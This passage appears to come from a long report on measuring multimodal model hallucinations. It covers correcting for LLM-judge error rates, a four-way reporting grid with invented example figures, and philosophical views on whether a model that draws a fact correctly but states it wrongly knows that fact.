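If e is the same for text and pictures, subtracting one rate from the other cancels the e at the front, so the reported gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. GapEval's judge disagreed with people on 8% of its sample. If it made that many errors at random in both modalities, every reported gap would be 84% of the true gap.

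The four paired outcomes change unevenly. Here is an invented set of 100 facts, marked by a judge that flips 8% of verdicts:

| Outcome | True number | Expected number after judging |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right in both | 60 | 53.1 |
| Right in words only | 25 | 26.3 |
| Right in the picture only | 5 | 9.5 |
| Right in neither | 10 | 11.1 |

The gap between words and pictures falls from 20 points to 16.8, as the formula predicts. But the number of facts marked right only in the picture nearly doubles, because the judge wrongly moves more facts into this small group than out of it. Anyone looking for facts that a model can draw but not state should therefore check the facts in this group by hand.

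Real judges miss errors and wrongly flag correct details at different rates. The KnowVis judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, agreed with people on 94.5% of the checks in one part of the benchmark. But it found only 80.2% of the errors that people had marked, and 92.1% of the errors it reported were real. Together, these figures imply that it missed about 20% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the correct details.

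If a judge misses a share m of the errors and wrongly flags a share f of the correct details, it reports

f + (1 − m − f)r.

Suppose the true error rate is 40% in both text and pictures. A perfect judge of text would report 40%, but a judge with the KnowVis error rates would report about 33% for pictures. The pictures would wrongly seem about seven points more accurate than the text. A judge that too often rejected correct pictures would make them seem less accurate than the text.

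An evaluator who knows m and f can reverse the calculation and estimate the true rate as (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f). The accuracy of this estimate depends on the sample used to measure m and f. If people check 200 verdicts and find an error rate of 8%, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 12%, so a gap might shrink to 92% or 76% of its size.

A judge's error rate on one set of responses also may not hold for another. Shi and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on 1.5% of verdicts about written refusals and 3.0% of verdicts about edited pictures, in samples with equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts. If it had wrongly reported refusals in 1.5% of all responses to impossible requests, it would have reported about 16 among BAGEL's 1,050 responses, but it reported none.

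Five human annotators labelled the same 288 KnowVis checks and were unanimous on 82.6% of them, so some apparent judge errors may come from questions without a clear answer.

### A reporting format

A useful report would start with the same facts in both modalities and give each result one of four labels: right, wrong, left out or declined. "Left out" means that the model answered but didn't include the fact, and "declined" means that it said it couldn't answer or draw. Technical faults such as empty responses need a separate count. For 100 facts, an invented result might look like this:

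| Text answer | Picture right | Picture wrong | Left out of picture | Picture declined | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 48 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 70 |
| Wrong | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Left out | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Declined | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 58 | 34 | 6 | 2 | 100 |

The 17 facts that are right in text and wrong in the picture are either access failures or rendering failures. In the six cases where the model declined to answer in text but drew something false, it probably lacked the fact and had to guess to draw the picture. Reporting only the totals would hide both groups.

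Next to the grid, the evaluator would give the rates and the judge's errors for each modality:

| Measure | Text | Pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong, as a share of all facts | 15% | 34% |
| Wrong, as a share of facts not right | 50% | 81% |
| Left out | 5% | 6% |
| Declined | 10% | 2% |
| Errors that the judge missed | 5% | 20% |
| Correct details that the judge flagged | 2% | 2% |

The last two rows change the result. If the judge confuses right and wrong details but never mislabels omissions or refusals, correcting for these errors leaves text at about 14 wrong facts but raises pictures from 34 to about 41. The evaluator should estimate the judge's error rates by having people check text and picture answers separately, using answers from the same models and prompts as the main test.

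Publishing the label for every fact would also let readers apply their own definition of hallucination. Someone who doesn't count a misspelled label as a false claim could exclude those cases and recalculate the rate.

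## Whether a model with split answers knows the fact

Labeling each fact shows where a model's words and pictures disagree, but not whether the model knows the fact. For example, SenseNova-U1 wrongly stated Dulmark's jersey number as 69 but correctly drew it as 31. It isn't obvious whether the model knew the number before it drew anything.

There are at least four possible answers. Perhaps SenseNova-U1 knew the number, because reliably producing a fact in one modality is enough to count as knowing it. Perhaps it didn't, because knowing a number requires being able to use it in more than one task. Perhaps it knew the number as long as the number was stored somewhere inside it. Or the question may be badly posed, because a model is a set of loosely connected parts, and only a part doing a particular task can know anything.

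### One reliable modality is enough

The argument that SenseNova-U1 knew the number depends on the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics and which Firestone (2020) applies to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

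Firestone's main example is infants. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated in midair than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that infants knew about gravity all along. By the same reasoning, SenseNova-U1's drawings show that it knew the numbers, and its wrong written answers were failures of performance.

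But the distinction can also count against a system. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Anyone who attributes a failure to performance rather than competence should name the obstacle, remove it and check whether the failure disappears. SenseNova-U1 answered most written questions about the jerseys it had practiced on, so writing digits wasn't the obstacle. Letting it draw first is the closest thing to such a test, and it then stated five of 25 numbers correctly, up from none. This is good evidence that the model knew a few numbers it had failed to state, but it doesn't explain the other 20 failures.

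The model seems to lack a link from the player's name to the number in words. This could be an obstacle to showing knowledge, like a baby's clumsy hands, or it could be missing knowledge. Firestone points out that English speakers can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language, not because they have a performance problem.

Retraining can't easily settle whether a model already knew a fact. Firestone describes image classifiers that labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they relied on texture. After researchers retrained them on images in which only shape identified the object, the classifiers relied on shape. Firestone takes this to mean that they could have used shape before, but the retraining may have taught them how to use it.

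A better argument for the one-modality view is that neither the prompts nor luck can explain the drawings, so it seems odd to say that the model simply doesn't know the numbers.

### Is drawing the number more than a skill?

Even so, SenseNova-U1 may have known how to draw Dulmark's shirt without knowing that Dulmark's number is 31. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous in the 1940s. According to Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001), Ryle held that knowing how to do something is an ability, while knowing that something is true is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition.

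Ryle argued that knowing how to do something can't be a form of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his argument as a regress. Suppose that doing anything intelligently required first considering a proposition. People can consider a proposition intelligently or stupidly, so considering it intelligently would require first considering another proposition, and no one could ever begin.

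Stanley and Williamson replied that only intentional actions draw on know-how, and that people can use a fact without deliberately contemplating it. A driver can brake for a red light without thinking over the proposition that there is a red light ahead. They hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) quotes their analysis, which says that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it under a "practical mode of presentation".

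They need that last condition because a beginner could watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the condition doesn't solve the problem.

The dispute matters less for the jersey than one might expect. If Ryle was right, a correct drawing may show only an ability. If Stanley and Williamson were right, the ability involves knowing a proposition, but that proposition is something like "this is a way to draw Dulmark's jersey" rather than "Dulmark's number is 31". The encyclopedia mentions a punch-drunk boxer who can't explain his technique but can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." SenseNova-U1's picture similarly shows the number without putting it into words.

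Both sides also agree that an ability isn't enough for know-how. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Susie thinks that her smoking annoys Joe, but it's actually the way she taps the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. She can reliably annoy Joe, but she doesn't know how to. SenseNova-U1 might likewise have drawn the right digits without knowing how to, if the caption only made it recall a whole picture and nothing in the model treated 31 as a number.

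A drawing of Dulmark's jersey carries a particular piece of information, though, and can be right or wrong about the number, which is a reason to see more than skill in it. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM couldn't form new memories of facts or events. He still got better over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although someone had to explain the task to him each time. His skill at tracing carried no such information.

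A researcher could help separate a skill from knowledge of the number by asking for a mug with Dulmark's number on it, or a row of players in numerical order. A model that only reproduces a memorized picture should fail both. The jersey experiment didn't include such requests.

Ryle thought that people show they know a rule by following it rather than by reciting it. Janus-Pro and Harmon did something close to this when they drew new combinations of made-up words. By that standard, they had learned what a "leamasifer" is, even though they couldn't match it with the word "triangle".

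### Knowledge has to hold up across tasks

A stricter view is that knowing something means being able to use it in a range of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the fact that a short exam can show whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

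To make this precise, they define an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that labels every possible example 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions with this property:

if a person's f matches f\* on every question in the keystone, then f = f\*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it gets every keystone question right but still interprets the concept incorrectly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

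Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They classified examples incorrectly about 27% of the time. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

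A jersey number isn't a concept in this sense. Mancoridis and colleagues exclude single facts, such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, because they don't involve a general rule. But their point about exams still applies. Drawing a jersey with the right number from memory would work as a keystone for a person, since almost anyone who can do that can also say the number. It doesn't work for SenseNova-U1, which could draw the right number but couldn't say it.

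Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler kind of inconsistency in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The researchers call a model consistent if its judgment of an answer (validation) agrees with the answer it gave (generation).

If this test only asked for right answers, a model that approves everything would pass. For some tasks, Li and colleagues therefore asked the model at random for either a right answer (r = 1) or a wrong one (r = −1). If v is the model's later verdict, with 1 for "True" and −1 for "False", its answer and verdict are consistent only when v = r. For other tasks, the model had to pick out its own earlier answer from two options in random order. Guessing would score 50% on both kinds of task.

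GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, but its consistency varied widely by task. It was 52.0% on a task about which of two personas had written a text, and 95.3% on trivia questions. The trivia questions are the closest to jersey numbers, so even in 2023 a leading model was fairly consistent about ordinary facts when everything was in text.

One weakness of tests like these is that they count every slip as a lack of knowledge. A model that understands haiku but miscounts a syllable gets the same result as one that doesn't understand haiku. People make slips too, and Mancoridis and colleagues use examples rather than people's test scores to argue that humans wouldn't fail in the same way. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated picture of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation".

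It's also unclear how many uses of a fact a person or model must master to know it. Requiring success in the ordinary uses is more reasonable than requiring it in all of them, because no one would know anything by the stricter standard. The most ordinary use of a jersey number is to say it, so by the ordinary-use standard, SenseNova-U1 didn't know the numbers, no matter how well it drew them.

Li and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem is harder for this view to explain. They fine-tuned Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own consistent answers and verdicts, without giving it any correct answers. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%, and its answers and verdicts became more accurate. If knowledge requires consistency, the model gained knowledge although no one taught it any new facts. Supporters of the view can accept that, since a student who has memorized a formula also comes to know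 it better by using it, without learning any new facts.

### Whatever is stored inside

Perhaps a model knows whatever it has stored, even if its behavior doesn't always show it. People talk about memory this way when they say that a guest who can't recall a neighbor's name at a party but remembers it on the way home knew it all along.

The portraits support this view most strongly, because what Janus-Pro learned about Halsey Welson's face was stored in the same network that failed to describe it.

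Cho and Park found that information researchers can read from a model may hardly affect its answers. So if a probe could read the number 31 from SenseNova-U1's hidden states while the model was writing 69, that would not by itself show that the model knew the answer. Similarly, a botanist can work out a tree's age from its rings without the tree knowing how old it is.

In one version of a common account of belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Robert Stalnaker, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A number in the hidden states that never affects an output doesn't meet this condition.

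The obvious fix is to count only stored information that the model can use. SenseNova-U1 would qualify, because its stored numbers guided its drawings. But the argument then depends entirely on the drawings, so the view is hardly different from saying that one reliable modality is enough. Looking inside a model is still useful for explaining why its answers split, but it isn't enough to determine whether the model knows the fact.

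### People who can show what they can't say

Aerni and colleagues named modal aphasia after a human disorder, and they compare it with several cases in which people's visual and verbal abilities diverge. One is optic aphasia, which Beauvois described in a 1982 paper. People with this condition have trouble naming objects they see, though they can recognize the objects and name them by touch.

Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues (2024) report an example in *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia*. AA, an 81-year-old woman who had had a stroke, named only 12 of 25 objects by sight. She named 22 of the same 25 by touch, and 36 of 38 objects from spoken definitions. In another test, she correctly sorted all 32 pictures into animals, vegetables and tools. When she heard an object's name, she could draw it from memory well enough for healthy people to recognize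 it.

After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she wrongly used the same name for a pair of tweezers and a battery. She also called an old telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past", which suggests that she recognized it as something no longer in use.

Veronelli and colleagues separately tested each step from seeing a shape to finding a word, rather than asking in general whether AA knew what a battery was. They concluded that AA could get at least some of an object's meaning from sight but often couldn't reach its name. This is a good approach for studying split answers in AI systems because it shows which steps work and which don't.

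Tests that are too easy can miss a patient's difficulty in understanding pictures. Researchers had explained optic aphasia by proposing separate stores of visual and verbal meaning, with a broken connection between them. In *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual and Semantic Processing*, Hillis and Caramazza (1995) found that another patient, DHY, also did well on the usual picture tests but did much worse when the tests required more detailed knowledge of the objects. They argued that there is a single store of meaning, and that DHY had only partial access to it from sight. Partial access could also explain why SenseNova-U1 learned to name badge shapes but not jersey numbers.

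AA's case differs from the models' in two ways. AA had spent decades learning the names of things before the stroke damaged a route that used to work, while SenseNova-U1 may never have had a working route from its pictures to words. AA's problem also arose when an object was in front of her. She could describe visual details from memory, and correctly gave the usual colors of all 40 objects she saw as black-and-white drawings, whereas ChatGPT-5 did badly when it had to describe film posters from memory.

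Eyewitnesses are a more familiar case. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. Everyone then had to pick the robber out of eight photographs. According to the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who had described the robber did 25% worse than people who had listed US states and capitals instead, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

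The effect appears real but smaller than that. In the same report, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with two timings. People who described the robber right after the video were 4% less likely to pick the right face, and those who did so 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, review evidence that describing a face even tends to help when people do it immediately and the test comes later.

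Faces are hard to describe, so police and courts don't assume that witnesses who describe a face badly have forgotten it, and show them photographs. This seems to support the view that one reliable modality is enough, but only for things that are hard to describe. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* reports that overshadowing is most likely when people are better at perceiving something than at talking about it. The number 31 isn't hard to describe, so a witness who could draw it on a shirt but not say it would be puzzling.

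Verbal overshadowing also concerns how describing something affects a later memory test. The models drew and wrote in separate conversations, so a bad description couldn't have interfered with a drawing. And people can convey a good deal about a face in words. In *Let's talk about faces*, pairs of people who described faces to each other were right 72% of the time about whether their two photographs showed the same person. They had the photographs in front of them, so this was easier than recalling a portrait from a name.

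### Knowledge belongs to a part and a task

Rejecting the question is most reasonable when an assistant sends a prompt to a separate image generator. If the generator has learned a poster and the language model hasn't, asking whether "the assistant" knows the poster is like asking whether two cooks know how to season a risotto when only one of them does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the risotto example to show that two people can do something together although neither knows how to do all of it. It's still clear which cook knows how to season the dish.

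This view works less well for Janus-Pro, which used one backbone for both its portraits and its answers, so the knowledge can't be credited to a second model. A defender could reply that the parts don't have to be separate networks, since Gemma seemed to have partly separate routes to the same name within one network.

People are also made of parts, and we still say that people know things. But neurologists do talk about the parts when the usual sharing of information between them breaks down. Veronelli and colleagues suggest that objects AA saw activated their meanings in the right half of her brain, but that too little of this information reached the language areas in the left half. AA also did badly at matching related pictures and at miming the use of objects she saw. It is still fair to say that AA knows what a hammer is, because she named most objects by touch and correctly mimed how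 to use all 15 objects she heard named. For SenseNova-U1's jersey numbers, there were only two main tests, and they gave opposite results.

Tying knowledge to a part and a task can make claims about it too narrow to be useful. If SenseNova-U1 knows Dulmark's number only when drawing from one particular caption, saying that it "knows" the number doesn't help predict its response to the next request. A claim about knowledge is useful because it covers untested cases, and it should cover as many as the evidence allows.

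SenseNova-U1 is best described as having learned the jersey numbers in a form it could use for drawing but, in most cases, not for answering in words. Whether that counts as knowing them depends partly on why someone is asking. A safety evaluator checking whether a model could reveal a dangerous fact should treat one reliable modality as enough, but a user who plans to rely on written answers needs the model to be reliable in writing.

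### Wording a claim about what a model knows

Most of the disagreement disappears if a claim names the model, the modality, the prompt and the reliability of the result. Here are some loose claims about results from 2023 to 2026, with more careful versions:

| Loose claim | Careful claim |
|---|---|
| SenseNova-U1 knows the jersey numbers. | After training on pictures, SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of 50 numbers correctly from captions used in training. Asked in text, without a picture, it stated none. |
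| ChatGPT-5 doesn't know what famous film posters look like. | Given only the titles of nine posters in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 failed about 45% of the requirements in its descriptions and about 6% in its pictures. |
| BAGEL knows the ten invented people. | After training on text, BAGEL answered every written question about their attributes. It drew 3 of 30 pictures correctly from their names, and 19 of 30 when it reasoned in writing first. |
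| ChatGPT knows that 7 + 8 = 15. | In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for the sum, but "False" when asked whether the equation was true. |

The last careful claim still lacks a reliability figure, because ChatGPT answered each question only once and we can't tell how often it would repeat those answers. The jersey scores cover 50 facts, so they don't show how reliably the model draws any one of them. A claim about Dulmark alone would need a result from repeated drawings, such as 18 correct numbers in 20 attempts.

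Testing only 50 jerseys also leaves the true success rates uncertain. If these jerseys are typical of what SenseNova-U1 would learn from similar training, 44 correct drawings are consistent with a true rate of about 76% to 95%, and no correct text answers with a rate of up to about 7%. The results support saying that SenseNova-U1 rarely or never states the numbers when asked directly in text. Saying that it can't state them is slightly too strong, and it did produce a few when it drew first.

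Saying that a model "knows" a fact, without qualification, is reasonable shorthand when the model gives the same correct answer in words and in pictures, on repeated attempts, and with several wordings of the question. It's misleading when only one of those conditions holds, because readers will assume the others hold too.
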